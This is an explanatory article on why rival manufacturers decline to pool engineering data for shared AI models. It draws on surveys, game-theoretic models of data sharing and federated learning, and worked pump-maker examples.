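# Why competing manufacturers refuse to pool data for shared AI models, and what federated learning can change

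## Engineering data, shared models and the argument for refusing

Engineering data are the records a manufacturer creates in designing, testing and making its products. Firms in the same industry create similar records because they work on similar problems. Two makers of industrial pumps, for example, both design impellers, simulate water flow through them, mill housings and monitor bearing wear. Engineers use such records to train AI models that predict, for instance, when a machine will fail or how a new shape will behave before anyone builds it. A shared model is one that several firms train on their data and more than one of them uses. Models usually improve with more data, so rivals could often get a better model by training it together. Most manufacturers nevertheless keep their data to themselves, although some rivals in drug discovery and machine building have worked together.

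### What the records contain

The files of a fictional pump maker illustrate the main kinds of engineering data. Its computer-aided design (CAD) model of an impeller contains the exact surfaces of the blades, the steps the designer took to build them, the alloy and the tolerances, such as a 30 mm bore that may be at most 0.02 mm too wide. A flow simulation divides the space around that geometry into several million small cells and computes the pressure and velocity of the water in each one. The geometry, settings and result together make one record. A model can learn from many such records to estimate the result directly from the geometry in seconds, whereas the simulation takes hours.

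A machine-tool program is a text file that controls a milling machine. A line such as `G01 X42.5 Y10.0 F300` means a straight cut to the point 42.5 mm across and 10 mm up, at 300 mm per minute. The program runs to thousands of lines, and its speeds often come from years of testing how fast a particular cutter can go through a particular alloy before it starts to chatter. A vibration log is a table of sensor readings from a bearing, with the time, the shaft speed and, if someone recorded it, the date the bearing failed. According to Intradefairs' *Smart manufacturing must embrace big data*, engineers have to track vibrations on timescales of seconds or less but can average temperatures over ten minutes or longer, and irregularly sampled measurements are of little use.

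Very little engineering data is public. Developers of language models could start from the enormous amount of text that people publish anyway. Kalyan Veeramachaneni, a research scientist at MIT, told a symposium covered by MIT Sloan that manufacturing has no equivalent because there is "no universal availability of data from turbines, cars, or other signals". Firms don't ordinarily publish their milling programs, which contain the know-how that lets them mill faster than their competitors.

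Some of the data do not exist in usable form even inside the firm. Erdsiek and Rost (2022), in *Datenbewirtschaftung in deutschen Unternehmen*, surveyed 1,177 German firms in manufacturing and the information sector around the turn of 2022. Among the manufacturers, 73% systematically stored product data digitally, 60% stored production or process data, and only 25% stored research and development data. Bakalis and Büchel (2024), in *Datennutzung und Data Sharing*, found a similar share for research and development data, 24%, among industrial firms and industry-related service firms in autumn 2023. About two thirds of their respondents said their business generated no such data. Therefore, only some manufacturers could contribute data to a shared model, and fewer still could contribute design and test records.

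### Why more data help, and why a rival's help most

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs match known examples. To predict bearing failures, an engineer feeds in vibration logs from bearings that failed and bearings that did not, and a program changes the parameters to bring the predictions closer to what happened. If only four bearings failed and all of them ran in the hottest hall of the plant, the model may treat a hot hall as the sign of failure. Sweeney, Barker and Shank, in *Trustworthy AI Data Communities (AI-DCs)*, describe this as the basic handicap of small firms. Correlations in a small training set may stem from chance, and a single small or medium-sized firm usually cannot get enough data to rule that out. About 74% of manufacturing firms in the United States have fewer than 20 employees.

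A learning curve shows how a model's error changes with the amount of training data. The error usually falls steeply at first and then levels off, so the thousandth example reduces it much less than the tenth. In the simplest case, averaging $n$ independent measurements, the random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many measurements, and halving it again takes sixteen times the original number. Models of machines and flows have different curves, but these also flatten.

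Two features of the curve matter to a firm considering its competitors' data. First, what counts as an example depends on the task. A year of readings from a healthy bearing adds many millions of numbers to the log but no failures, so a firm with huge archives can still be on the steep part of the curve for the events it most wants to predict. Thor Wuest, a professor of mechanical engineering, even suggests in Smart Industry's *Unlocking collective intelligence* (2025) that small manufacturers deliberately make scrap parts when they have few orders, because production data contain so few bad parts to learn from. Second, more of the same data cannot correct errors that come from conditions the firm has never met. A pump maker that has only sold pumps for clean water will not learn how they wear in slurry by logging clean water for another ten years.

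A competitor's records are attractive because they concern the same sort of product, and so bear on the same task, but come from other customers, materials and machines, and so fill gaps. The nearest thing to a direct test in manufacturing comes from a workshop on chip making reported by NIST, the US standards institute. Participants compared models trained on data from several machines with a baseline of individual machines, and found that training data from similar operations at different factories gave more robust models. They did this with existing staff and known technology, according to a summary in Semiconductor Engineering in November 2025. The result supports the claim that a similar factory's data are worth having, but it may not carry over to two machine shops with different equipment and record keeping, because chip factories run unusually similar processes and the participants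 were firms willing to attend a workshop on data sharing.

The more similar another firm's products are to a manufacturer's own, the more useful its data are for training a shared model, but the more likely the two firms are to sell to the same customers.

### Ways of training together

Firms can learn from one another's data in three ways, which differ in who holds the data. In a data pool, they copy their records to one place and train a model on the whole collection. In a vendor's arrangement, a supplier of machines or software trains a model on its customers' data and sells the result back to them as a product or service. Bakalis and Büchel give the example of machine makers that combine sensor readings from many customers to predict breakdowns more precisely. The customers need not deal with one another, or even know who the others are, but the vendor sees all their data. In federated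 learning, each firm keeps its data, trains on it locally, and sends out only a model update, which contains the changed parameters. A coordinator merges the firms' updates into a common model. In all three arrangements, two competitors can end up using the same model, which is better because it was trained on data from both.

### Rivals and partners

Much of what manufacturers and politicians call data sharing takes place between firms that do not compete. *Datasharing-Anreize im Kontext von Data Act und Data Governance Act* (Liebe, Bürger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sharing within a firm's own ecosystem of manufacturers, suppliers, service providers and customers from sharing outside it. Firms along a supply chain have largely compatible interests. A car maker that tells its supplier how a part wears gets a better part, and the supplier keeps the contract. They can quarrel over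 price, and each may worry that the other will use the data to bargain harder, but neither loses sales because the other's product improves.

Even so, companies share less data with partners than they say they want to. Industrial News' *AVEVA report exposes industrial data-sharing gap* describes research commissioned by the industrial software company AVEVA, in which 74% of industrial leaders called digital ecosystems a top strategic priority and 27% reported sharing data substantially or extensively with partners. AVEVA sells software for sharing data, so it has a commercial interest in showing a wide gap.

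When a supplier serves a whole industry, sharing data with it can also mean sharing with rivals. In Germany, 34% of electrical and mechanical engineering firms shared data in 2022, a relatively high proportion. iwd (2022) attributed this to machine builders who use data from their machines in operation to improve their products. To each customer, sending such data to the builder looks like sharing along the supply chain. But if the builder then trains one model for all its customers, any competitors among them share that model without having agreed to do so.

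### How many share, and what the others say

Official and academic surveys do not measure how many manufacturers share engineering data with competitors. Their headline figures cover sharing with wider groups of recipients, so they are useful mainly as upper limits on that number.

Bakalis and Büchel surveyed 1,010 German industrial and related service firms by telephone in autumn 2023. Of these, 19% passed data to other companies and 39% received data from them, almost unchanged from the year before. The share that gave data to competitors can therefore be no higher than 19%, and it is probably much lower. Product data were the only type that firms shared on a large scale, and a firm can send product data to customers and suppliers without telling a competitor how it designs or makes anything.

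Newer British figures are broader still. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), the official survey of the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, covered 4,450 businesses of all sectors, interviewed between October 2025 and January 2026. Among those that handled digitised data, 14% said they shared data outside their organisation, as did 40% of the large ones. Interviewers asked "Does your business share data outside of your organisation?" and explained that this included any movement of data to other organisations or individuals, paid or free. Some respondents may have counted tax returns and others may not have. Only about 7% of the businesses with a definite outcome completed the interview, and roughly 300 of those that did were manufacturers.

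DSIT also asked businesses how they would feel about their own data "being used to help train external AI models". 73% said they would be uncomfortable, including 48% who would be very uncomfortable, and 18% said they would be comfortable, with few significant differences between sectors. But DSIT's examples were ChatGPT and Copilot. A manufacturer that doesn't want its drawings used to train a general-purpose chatbot might answer differently about a failure model that it trains and owns jointly with four other pump makers.

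On reasons, the most detailed recent list is in Bitkom's *Data Economy und Data Act* (2025), from the German digital industry association. It surveyed 605 firms with at least 20 employees in the spring of 2025. While 41% obtained data on data markets, only 16% offered any. Bitkom asked the 500 firms that offered none why not, and allowed several answers:

| Reason for offering no data | Share of the 500 firms |
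|---|---|
| Data protection rules do not allow it | 56% |
| Unsure whether sharing is legal | 42% |
| Fear of passing on trade secrets by accident | 31% |
| Data not directly compatible | 28% |
| Fear that other states will use the data against the firm | 24% |
| Difficulty agreeing with potential partners | 19% |
| Not economically attractive | 16% |
| Do not want to strengthen competitors | 13% |
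| No suitable taker known | 12% |

These answers come from firms across the whole economy, including retailers and consultancies. Data protection, the top answer, is probably less of an obstacle for engineering data, because data protection law covers information about people, and a vibration log or a flow simulation seldom contains any. In the British survey, manufacturers were also less likely than firms in most sectors to handle personal data other than their own employees'.

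The 13% for competitors is harder to interpret, because Bitkom asked about data markets, where anyone could take the data, and most firms have never had a concrete proposal from a competitor to consider. The figure is less than half that for trade secrets, but this may not mean that managers worry more about losing know-how than about strengthening a rival. In the same survey, 23% of firms agreed that data spaces, which are common technical and legal frameworks for exchange between companies, threaten their business model. Few industrial companies have joined one. Of the 160 industrial companies in an earlier Bitkom survey, reported by Springer Professional, 77% knew of Manufacturing-X, a data-sharing initiative for the sector, and 1% had taken part.

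Much of the refusal in the statistics may come from indifference rather than fear. Liebe and colleagues cite a figure of about 70% of firms that do not want to start sharing data because they see no benefit in it. They add that owners tend to value their data more highly than potential buyers do, so the two sides fail to agree on a price. ZEW's *Data Sharing von Unternehmen* (2024), based on answers from about 1,400 German firms in manufacturing and the information sector in January 2023, reports that many perceived legal obstacles and were unsure what they would gain. In the survey of the German chambers of commerce, DIHK's *Künstliche Intelligenz, Souveränität und Resilienz* (2026), only 15% of firms named lack of access to other firms' data as a difficulty, down from 17% a year earlier. Indifference does not explain why a manufacturer would still decline when it knows that a competitor's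 data would improve its model.

### The argument, premise by premise

Such a manufacturer can reason as follows.

1. The shared model helps the rival too. The rival's products or costs improve, and the firm loses profit even if no secret gets out. This is the competitive loss.
2. Secrets leak. Shared records, model updates or the finished model may disclose protected know-how, which is IP leakage.
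3. The first contributor is exposed. It has borne costs and given away something it cannot take back, while the others have not yet committed themselves. They may still walk away, or they may free-ride, using the model while contributing little or nothing. This is the first-mover disadvantage.
4. The law does not repair the damage. A lawsuit comes after the event, and no court can make a rival's engineers forget what they have learned.
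5. Therefore the firm should keep its data.

Competitive loss, leakage and the exposure of the first contributor are independent reasons to refuse. Even if training leaked nothing and all firms contributed at the same instant, the rival's pumps would still last longer than before. A leaked milling program could also reach a competitor through a partner that sells on another continent and takes no customers away itself. Weak legal protection makes leaks and broken promises more damaging, but it gives no reason to refuse where nobody does wrong. Stronger laws would not remedy competitive loss, since a rival that sells better pumps thanks to a model it was entitled to use has done nothing unlawful.

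A simple inequality shows how the reasons combine. A firm gains from contributing only if

$$G > C + pD(1-r) + E$$

where $G$ is the profit it earns from its own better model, $C$ the competitive loss, $p$ the probability of a damaging leak, $D$ the damage from one, $r$ the fraction of that damage the law would restore, and $E$ the expected cost of going first. Take invented values in millions of euros: $G = 10$, $C = 6$, $D = 20$ and $E = 2$, with $p = 0.2$ and $r = 0.25$. The right-hand side comes to 6 + 3 + 2 = 11, and the firm refuses. A technique that made leaks impossible would bring it down to 8, and the firm would join. With a competitive loss of 12 in place of 6, the same technique would change nothing, because the loss alone exceeds the gain. This is why a remedy aimed at one premise, as federated learning is aimed mainly at leakage, can succeed completely on its own terms and leave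 the decision where it was. How large $C$ is in relation to $G$ depends on how the firms compete, which profit models can work out.

The argument also assumes that refusing leaves the market unchanged, though its defenders rarely say so. If two pump makers train a model together and a third stays out, the third still faces stronger competitors. It is worse off even though it contributed nothing, and it has no better model to offset the loss.

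## When a rival's gain costs more than one's own improvement is worth

Competitive loss, the profit a firm loses when its rival's model gets better, can occur even when no data leaks. Suppose two pump makers train a model together to predict how efficiently an impeller will run, and neither sees the other's drawings or test results. Both then design pumps that use less electricity. A waterworks that used to pay the first maker extra for its more efficient pumps can now get equally efficient ones from the second, so it asks for a lower price. The first maker may then earn less from its pumps even though they have improved.

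*Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2024) analyzes an extreme case in which two firms, for example developers of self-driving software, sell the output of their models to customers who care only about quality and price. If the firms share fully, their models become equally good, and each firm undercuts the other to win all the customers. Because the paper assumes that serving another customer costs nothing, the price falls to zero and both firms lose all their revenue.

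Pump makers would probably not lose that much, because customers also choose a pump for its delivery time, its spare parts or how well fitters know it. The more pumps differ in these ways, the less a rival's improvement hurts, but the rival's data are also less useful.

### The condition for agreeing

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, worked out when the gain exceeds the loss. In their model two firms each make one product. If firm $i$ makes $q_i$ units and its rival $j$ makes $q_j$, firm $i$ can sell at the price

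$$p_i = 1 - q_i - \gamma q_j$$

The number $\gamma$ measures how similar the products are. When $\gamma = 0$, the rival's output has no effect on the firm's price, and when $\gamma$ is close to 1, the rival's output lowers that price almost as much as the firm's own output does. A negative $\gamma$ describes products that people use together, such as pumps and motors.

Data lower the cost of production. A firm that trains on $n$ records has an expected unit cost of

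$$c = a + \frac{b}{n^\beta}$$

where $a$ is the cost with a perfect model, $b$ sets how much the model matters, and $\beta$ sets how fast the learning curve falls. A small $\beta$ means a hard task, on which the error falls slowly. With $\beta = 0.5$ the curve has the $1/\sqrt{n}$ shape of the averaging example in the previous section. Tsoy and Konstantinov show that the same mathematics covers a model that improves the product and leaves its cost alone.

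In quantity competition, each firm chooses how much to make, and the price depends on the total. When each has chosen its best output given the other's, firm $i$ makes

$$q_i = \frac{2-\gamma-2c_i+\gamma c_j}{4-\gamma^2}$$

and its profit is the square of that number. A cut of one cent in its own cost raises the top of the fraction by two cents, and a cut of one cent in the rival's cost lowers it by $\gamma$ cents.

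Now the firms consider giving each other all their records, so that both train on $n_1 + n_2$. Firm $i$ expects a higher profit, and agrees, if

$$(2-\gamma)\left(n_i^{-\beta}-(n_1+n_2)^{-\beta}\right) > \gamma\left(n_j^{-\beta}-n_i^{-\beta}\right)$$

The left side is $2-\gamma$ times the firm's own improvement, which is how much the data-dependent part of its cost falls when it trains on all the records. The right side is $\gamma$ times the firm's current lead, which is how much lower that part of its cost is than the rival's. The firm loses this lead by pooling because both firms end up with the same cost. Rearranged, the condition requires twice the firm's own saving to exceed $\gamma$ times the rival's saving.

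A firm with less data than its rival always agrees because it has no lead to lose. Two firms with equal amounts also agree, as long as $\gamma$ is below 1. Firms whose products complement each other always agree too, which is consistent with relations being easier along a supply chain. Only a firm with more data than its rival might refuse. The constants $a$ and $b$ have dropped out, so a more valuable model increases what each firm stands to gain or lose but doesn't change whether it agrees.

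### Two pairs of pump makers

Suppose two makers of very similar pumps have 600 and 400 records, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.8$. For the larger firm, the left side is 1.2 × (0.0408 − 0.0316) = 0.0110 and the right side is 0.8 × (0.0500 − 0.0408) = 0.0073. The left side is greater, so the larger firm agrees to pool, and so does the smaller one.

If the firms have 700 and 300 records, the larger one already has a good model and a large lead. For that firm, the left side of the inequality shrinks to 0.0074 and the right side grows to 0.0160, so it refuses. If the two firms made less similar pumps, with $\gamma = 0.2$, the two sides would be 0.0111 and 0.0040, and the larger firm would agree again.

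With invented costs of $a = 0.3$ and $b = 2$, the larger firm's profit changes as follows. The gain is the extra profit it would earn if only its own model improved, and the competitive loss is the profit it then loses when the rival's model improves too.

| Records, own and rival's | Similarity $\gamma$ | Gain from own better model | Competitive loss | Net change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
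| 600 and 400 | 0.8 | 10.0% | 8.0% | +2.0% |
| 700 and 300 | 0.8 | 6.4% | 10.7% | −4.3% |
| 700 and 300 | 0.2 | 4.4% | 1.9% | +2.5% |

In the second row, the smaller firm's profit would rise by 30%. The larger firm's costs would also fall, but it would still lose money on the deal. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that whenever $\gamma$ is positive, a firm agrees only if its rival brings more than a certain share of the combined data. In these examples, this minimum share is about 37% at $\gamma = 0.8$ and about 20% at $\gamma = 0.2$.

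Firms refuse some deals that would benefit customers. Tsoy and Konstantinov show that when firms compete on quantity, pooling data raises the combined benefit to firms and customers if the firms' unit costs differ by no more than $\gamma/6$. With 700 and 300 records, the costs differ by 0.04 and the limit is 0.13, so the deal that the larger firm refuses would be good for the market as a whole.

### Price competition and harder tasks

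Price competition, in which each firm sets a price and makes whatever customers order, is usually fiercer because a small price cut can draw away many orders. The condition stays the same except that $2-\gamma-\gamma^2$ replaces $2-\gamma$ on the left. At $\gamma = 0.8$, the firm's own improvement is therefore weighted by 0.56 instead of 1.2, and even a firm with 600 records refuses to pool with a rival that has 400. It would gain about 14% from its own better model and lose about 17% from the rival's. It would agree only if the rival brought at least 42% of the data.

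Agreement is more likely on harder tasks, because the firm with more data still has a lot to learn from extra records. On an easy task, it is already on the flat part of its learning curve and gains little from them. The effect is small in these examples. In quantity competition, going from $\beta = 0.5$ to the much easier $\beta = 1$ raises from 37% to 39% the share of the combined records that the rival must bring for the larger firm to agree. A firm with 620 records facing a rival with 380 would therefore agree on the harder task and refuse on the easier one. For most pairs, the similarity of the products matters far more than the difficulty of the task.

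Economists had studied information sharing between competitors long before this, and they found the opposite pattern for information about demand. *Duopoly information equilibrium* (Vives, 1984) considers two firms that sell similar goods and have private information about an uncertain market. Each firm does best to share that information if they compete on price and to withhold it if they compete on quantity. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) also finds that firms competing on quantity share nothing about demand.

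A demand forecast changes how many pumps a firm makes or what it charges, but does not make anyone's pump cheaper to produce or better. If two firms both learn that orders will be strong, they both expand output and push the price down if they compete by choosing quantities, or both raise prices if they compete by choosing prices. *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing* (Li, 1985) found that quantity-setting firms do reveal information specific to themselves. *A general model of information sharing in oligopoly* (Raith, 1993) brought almost all of these results under one theory. Its main principle, as Currarini and Feri summarise it in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, is that a firm always benefits when rivals know more about its situation, but may lose when they know more about their own. These results do not settle whether to share a failure log, because a failure log changes the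 rival's costs or products themselves.

### Holding some records back

Firms can also share only part of their data. Tsoy and Konstantinov model two firms that compete on quantity and bargain over what fraction of its records each will give the other. They assume that the firms choose the fractions that maximize the product of their gains, a standard model of bargaining. Under this assumption, the firm with less data shares all of it, while the firm with more usually withholds some.

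Under their approximate formula, with $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the firm with 700 records gives about 120 of them in return for all 300 of the rival's. With the costs used above, the larger firm's profit rises by about 3% and the smaller one's by about 8%, so a pair that would reject full pooling can still trade. But the amount the larger firm gives falls very quickly as the gap widens. A firm with ten times as much data as its rival would share less than half a percent of its own data. That may be too few records to justify the legal fees, which the model leaves out.

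### Three firms or twenty

With more than two firms, the choice of partners matters too. Suppose three pump makers have 400 records each, compete on quantity, and have the same costs, with $\gamma = 0.8$. If two of them pool their records, their profits rise by 17% each and the third's falls by 13%. If the third then joins, all three have profits 15% above their starting level. The third firm has much to gain from joining, but the other two would rather keep it out, because its better model would lower their profits by more than its 400 records would raise them.

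*The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example, in which customers all go to the firm with the most accurate model. Two firms that exchange data each get half the market, but if they let in another firm, each gets only a third. In the paper, an arrangement is stable if no group of firms could all do better by breaking away and exchanging data only among themselves, even if everyone left behind pooled everything. This winner-takes-all market always has a stable arrangement, but there may be none if customers spread more evenly across firms. A firm can then win a few customers with a slightly better model, so it will accept lopsided deals, and those deals keep breaking groups up.

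Tsoy and Konstantinov simulated markets of three, four and five firms, drawing random dataset sizes 10,000 times for each setting. The firms proposed data-sharing groups to one another, starting with the firm that had the most data. As with two firms, the average group got smaller as products became more similar and tasks became easier. They also considered a treaty that takes effect only if every firm signs. Whether it takes effect depends on the firm with the most data, which earns the most without it.

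In a market with many small firms, each firm loses much less when one rival improves. With two equal firms at $\gamma = 0.8$, the rival's better model cancels 40% of the extra output that a firm gets from its own. With twenty equal firms, one partner's better model cancels only about 5%, because most of the damage falls on the other eighteen. But if all twenty join, the losses from the nineteen rivals' better models add up to 93% of the firm's extra output. Two machine shops among many therefore have good reason to train a model together, but little reason to invite the whole industry.

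### Does free-riding make firms withhold data?

The firm with less data gets more out of a shared model than it puts in. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market*, asked whether this free-riding makes the other firm hold back its records. In their analysis, two firms with similar products decide first whether to join in federated learning, then how much of their data to use, and then what prices to charge. If either firm refuses to join, each trains alone.

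Meng and colleagues found that firms that join contribute all their data. Each extra record improves the shared model equally for both firms, but a firm's profit depends more on its own quality than on its rival's, so adding the record increases its profit overall.

This seems to contradict the bargaining result, in which the larger firm kept back most of its records. The two models differ in what a firm can do with the records it withholds. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, a firm still trains on them and adds the rival's data. In Meng and colleagues' model, a firm that joins uses only the shared model, so the withheld records are wasted. Real firms can often train a shared model further on their own data, so their incentive to hold back their best records is probably stronger than Meng and colleagues' result suggests.

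A firm joins only if its rival's improvement, divided by its own, is less than $(2-\gamma^2)/\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.8$ the limit is 1.7, so the firm with more data refuses if its rival's model would improve more than 1.7 times as much as its own. At $\gamma = 0.2$ the limit is 9.8. With the learning curve used above, this is exactly Tsoy and Konstantinov's condition for price competition. The firm with less data always wants to join, but the firm with more refuses if the products are too similar or the data gap is too large, regardless of which firm started with the better product.

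Could the smaller firm pay the larger one to take part? Meng and colleagues found that this works only at intermediate levels of competition. In one of their numerical settings the firms have 30 and 10 units of data, and quality grows with the square root of the data used. Their formulas then give three ranges:

- Below $\gamma$ of about 0.48, the larger firm joins without being paid.
- Between 0.48 and 0.78, it would lose by joining, but the smaller firm gains more than that and can cover the loss.
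- Above 0.78, the smaller firm's gain is too small to cover the loss. The two products have become so alike that price cuts pass most of the benefit on to customers.

When firms compete on price, pooling data lowers the closest rivals' combined profit, so no way of dividing it can make both better off. In quantity competition between firms with 700 and 300 records, however, the smaller firm gained about five times what the larger firm lost, so it could compensate the larger firm and still be better off. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) studies a contract for dividing such gains and finds that sharing helps most when the task is hard or the firms start with similar datasets.

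The conclusion that the weaker firm always wants to join also depends on how customers choose. In Werner and colleagues' model, where customers consider only quality and price, the weaker firm's revenue rises with its quality only until that quality reaches four sevenths of its rival's. Beyond that point, the products become so similar that the firm loses more to price competition than it gains from a better AI model. A firm that relies on selling a cheap, adequate pump might therefore choose not to catch up with the market leader.

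### When the market does not grow

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's main model, lower costs lead to lower prices and customers buy more, which creates extra profit for the firms to divide. In some industrial markets, lower prices don't increase sales. A city that must replace forty pumps this year will not buy fifty because they have become cheaper. In an appendix, Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that customers spend a fixed total on two identical products. Each firm's profit then depends only on its cost relative to its rival's, and the firm with more data never gains from sharing. Equal firms gain nothing either, since their costs fall by the same amount.

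Tong and Manea (2026) show in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* that pooling data can even leave equal firms worse off. They model machines that generate training data as they work, such as factory robots. In one version of the model, two identical firms run a fixed number of machines at full capacity. If the firms pool their data, every machine produces more, and the extra output lowers the price. Suppose output rises by 10%. If a 1% fall in price makes customers buy 2% more, the price drops by roughly 5% and both firms earn more. If it makes them buy only 0.5% more, the price drops by about 17% and revenue falls by 9%.

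In this version, sharing is profitable only if the whole industry's revenue rises with output. Firms that could idle some machines would be less exposed, so the result fits industries with expensive equipment that has to keep running. When Tong and Manea let firms choose their capacity, the effect of adding competitors also depended on the market. The gain from pooling rose slightly with more competitors where the market absorbed extra output easily, but pooling always did harm where the price collapsed quickly.

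### How well the assumptions fit engineering data

All these results come from theory and simulation. Tsoy and Konstantinov call their contribution mostly conceptual, and the values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in the examples above are illustrative, not measured from any industry. Several of their assumptions also fit engineering data poorly.

The main model treats all records as samples of the same thing, so that only their number matters, but two pump makers' records differ in materials, sensors and customers. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested one kind of difference, in which each firm estimates a quantity that varies somewhat between firms. The more the firms differed, the less both gained from pooling, but the two gains shrank in the same proportion, so the larger firm's decision about whether to pool stayed the same. In practice, however, a barely profitable deal would no longer cover the cost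 of cleaning and converting the files.

Differences between firms can also favour sharing. If the firm with 700 records has tested its pumps only in clean water and the rival's 300 come from slurry, the larger firm may learn much more from those 300 than their number suggests. Dependence on the model may also matter, since Tsoy and Konstantinov show that a firm is more willing to share if its own costs depend heavily on the model and less willing if its rival's do. Counting records will therefore often make sharing look more or less worthwhile than it is.

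Later work modelled competition and differences in data together. *Coopetition in Heterogeneous Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Dachille and Liu, 2024) simulated an established firm and a newcomer on three public datasets. Joint training improved the models even when the firms' data differed strongly, but the firms trained together only if that improvement outweighed the loss from competition. *Cooperate to Compete* (Nguyen, Huynh and Pham, 2026) let organisations generate artificial data to fill gaps in their records, and tested this on standard collections of small images. The organisations generated less data when competition was stronger, and their combined benefit fell with both stronger competition and greater differences in their data. Images of clothes and animals differ greatly from vibration logs, so these experiments support the direction of the effects but provide little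 evidence of their size in manufacturing.

Firms in Tsoy and Konstantinov's model also know how much data the rival has. A real pump maker would have to ask, and the rival has a reason to exaggerate. In the first example, if the rival promised 400 usable records and delivered 300, the deal would turn from a profit into a loss for the larger firm, because the rival would contribute only 33% of the 900 pooled records. The rival may not know the true number itself, because some logs may turn out to be useless when an engineer opens them and finds no failure dates.

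Finally, the models leave out leaks, and both firms commit at the same moment, so neither risks contributing first. Adding these risks would only give firms more reasons to refuse. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that even without them, firms might not want to take part in federated learning.

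## Sharing terms that offset the rival's gain

When competing firms pool all their data, the stronger firm loses its lead. A contract could protect that lead by giving the weaker firm less data in return, or by making it pay for catching up. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, calculate how much data the weaker firm can receive without narrowing the stronger firm's lead.

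### An equal-gain contract

In their model, customers choose between firms by the quality of each firm's predictions, and prices play no part. A firm that trains on $N_i$ records after sharing has a precision $P(N_i)$, the probability that a customer who visits it buys something. Its market share is the probability that a customer visits it in the first place. If no firms remain outside the agreement, the firm's profit is

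$$u_i = \frac{P(N_i)^r}{\sum_j P(N_j)^r}\cdot P(N_i)$$

The fraction is the market share, and $r$ measures how strongly customers react to differences in precision. More data always raise a firm's precision, but with two firms, it loses market share if its rival's precision grows by a larger percentage.

A contract is Pareto-optimal when no alternative would raise one firm's profit without lowering another's. One theorem shows that this holds exactly when at least one firm receives everybody's data. If every firm still lacked some records, each could receive a few more, in amounts that raise all precisions by the same percentage. Market shares would stay the same, and every firm would sell to more of its visitors.

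The equal-gain contract follows this recipe as far as it goes. The firm with the most data receives everything, and each other firm receives just enough to keep pace:

$$P(N_i) = P(n_i)\cdot\frac{P(n_{\text{total}})}{P(n_{\text{largest}})}$$

Here $n_i$ is what firm $i$ had before sharing. All precisions rise by the same factor, so no firm takes customers from another and all profits grow by the same percentage.

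Suppose two pump makers have 600 and 400 records, with $P(n) = n/(n+500)$ and $r = 1$. Their precisions are then 0.545 and 0.444. With all 1,000 records, the larger firm's precision rises by 22%, to 0.667. The smaller firm's precision must also rise by 22%, to 0.543, which takes about 595 records, so it receives about 195 of its rival's 600. The table compares this contract with full sharing for this pair and two less equal ones.

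| Records before sharing | Full sharing: larger firm's profit | Full sharing: smaller firm's profit | Equal gain: records the smaller firm receives | Equal gain: both firms' profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 400 | +11% | +67% | about 195 | +22% |
| 700 and 300 | −6% | +127% | 75 | +14% |
| 900 and 100 | −35% | +871% | about 4 | +3.7% |

With the contract, the firm with 700 records would agree to share with the firm that has 300, which it would refuse to do under full sharing. The contract does little for the firms with 900 and 100 records, because every firm's gain equals the percentage by which the largest firm improves its own model, and adding 100 records to 900 improves that model only slightly.

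The firm with 900 records could offer more generous terms. It could give its rival up to about 28 of them, only 3% of its archive, and still come out ahead. At 28, the rival's profit would rise by almost 40%.

Payments between the firms could do more. Colin-Mourre and colleagues show that in their model full sharing always produces the highest combined profit. If one firm has 900 records and the other has 100, the smaller firm would gain about 1.7 times what the larger one lost, so it could compensate its rival and keep the rest. But the compensation would be more than five times the smaller firm's present profit, and it would probably have to borrow the money against a model that has not been trained yet. The result also depends on fixed prices, since price competition can leave the firms too little to divide.

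### A test on hotel bookings

The terms depend on how many records each firm has. Firms in this scheme send copies of their data to a trusted central party, so none can claim more records than it delivers. But a firm could withhold some records, keep training on them privately and leave its rivals with less data. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that withholding records never benefits the firm if each extra record improves the model less than the one before.

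They tested the contract on data from Expedia, a hotel booking site. The task was to predict which of 100 groups of similar hotels a customer would book. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on samples of different sizes to measure how precision grows with data. Then they divided 20,000 records among two to ten hypothetical firms and calculated that profits would rise by 8% to 68%. The smallest increase came with two unequal firms and an easy version of the task, in which the model made five guesses and needed only one to be right. The largest came with several similar firms and the hardest version, in which the model had a single guess.

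The measured curves did not flatten as regularly as the proof requires, so the team also checked whether firms could profit by hiding records. One firm acting alone could raise its profit by at most 0.038%, and two firms hiding records at the same time could raise theirs by at most 1.42%.

These results provide little evidence about very unequal firms. The most unequal pair in the test had 12,500 and 7,500 records, a ratio close to that of the first pair of pump makers. Gains rose with the number of firms partly because the total stayed at 20,000 records, so each firm in a larger group started with fewer.

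The imaginary firms all drew their hotel-search records at random from one website, with the same columns, so one record was worth as much as another. Engineering records can differ in value. A pump maker could fill its quota with logs from healthy bearings and keep back the twenty that end in a failure, and the proof against hiding data does not cover this. Working out how much to hand out under the contract also requires the learning curve for the combined data, which the researchers could measure because they had all the records. Rival manufacturers would have to let the central party train on their data first and settle the terms afterwards.

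### When partners can leave

An agreement that benefits every member can still break up if some members would do better on their own. Tang and colleagues found this for markets where customers spread across firms. An example with three pump makers, each with 400 records, illustrates the problem. It uses the same precision formula but assumes, as Tang and colleagues do, that firms care only about market share.

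If all three firms pool their data, each keeps a third of the market. If only two pool, they get 36.7% each and the third gets 26.5%. The excluded firm can then offer one of the partners all 400 of its records in exchange for only 300. If that partner accepts, its share rises to 37.5%, the excluded firm's rises to 35.5%, and the other partner's drops to 27%. The other partner can then make the same kind of offer, so the bidding never ends.

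Tang and colleagues prove that a stable exchange exists if partners split the revenue from their market shares equally. In this example, two firms would then stay together because neither could get more than 36.7% with anyone else, and the third would remain outside. But rivals who split their revenue would have little reason to compete, so they could expect questions from competition authorities.

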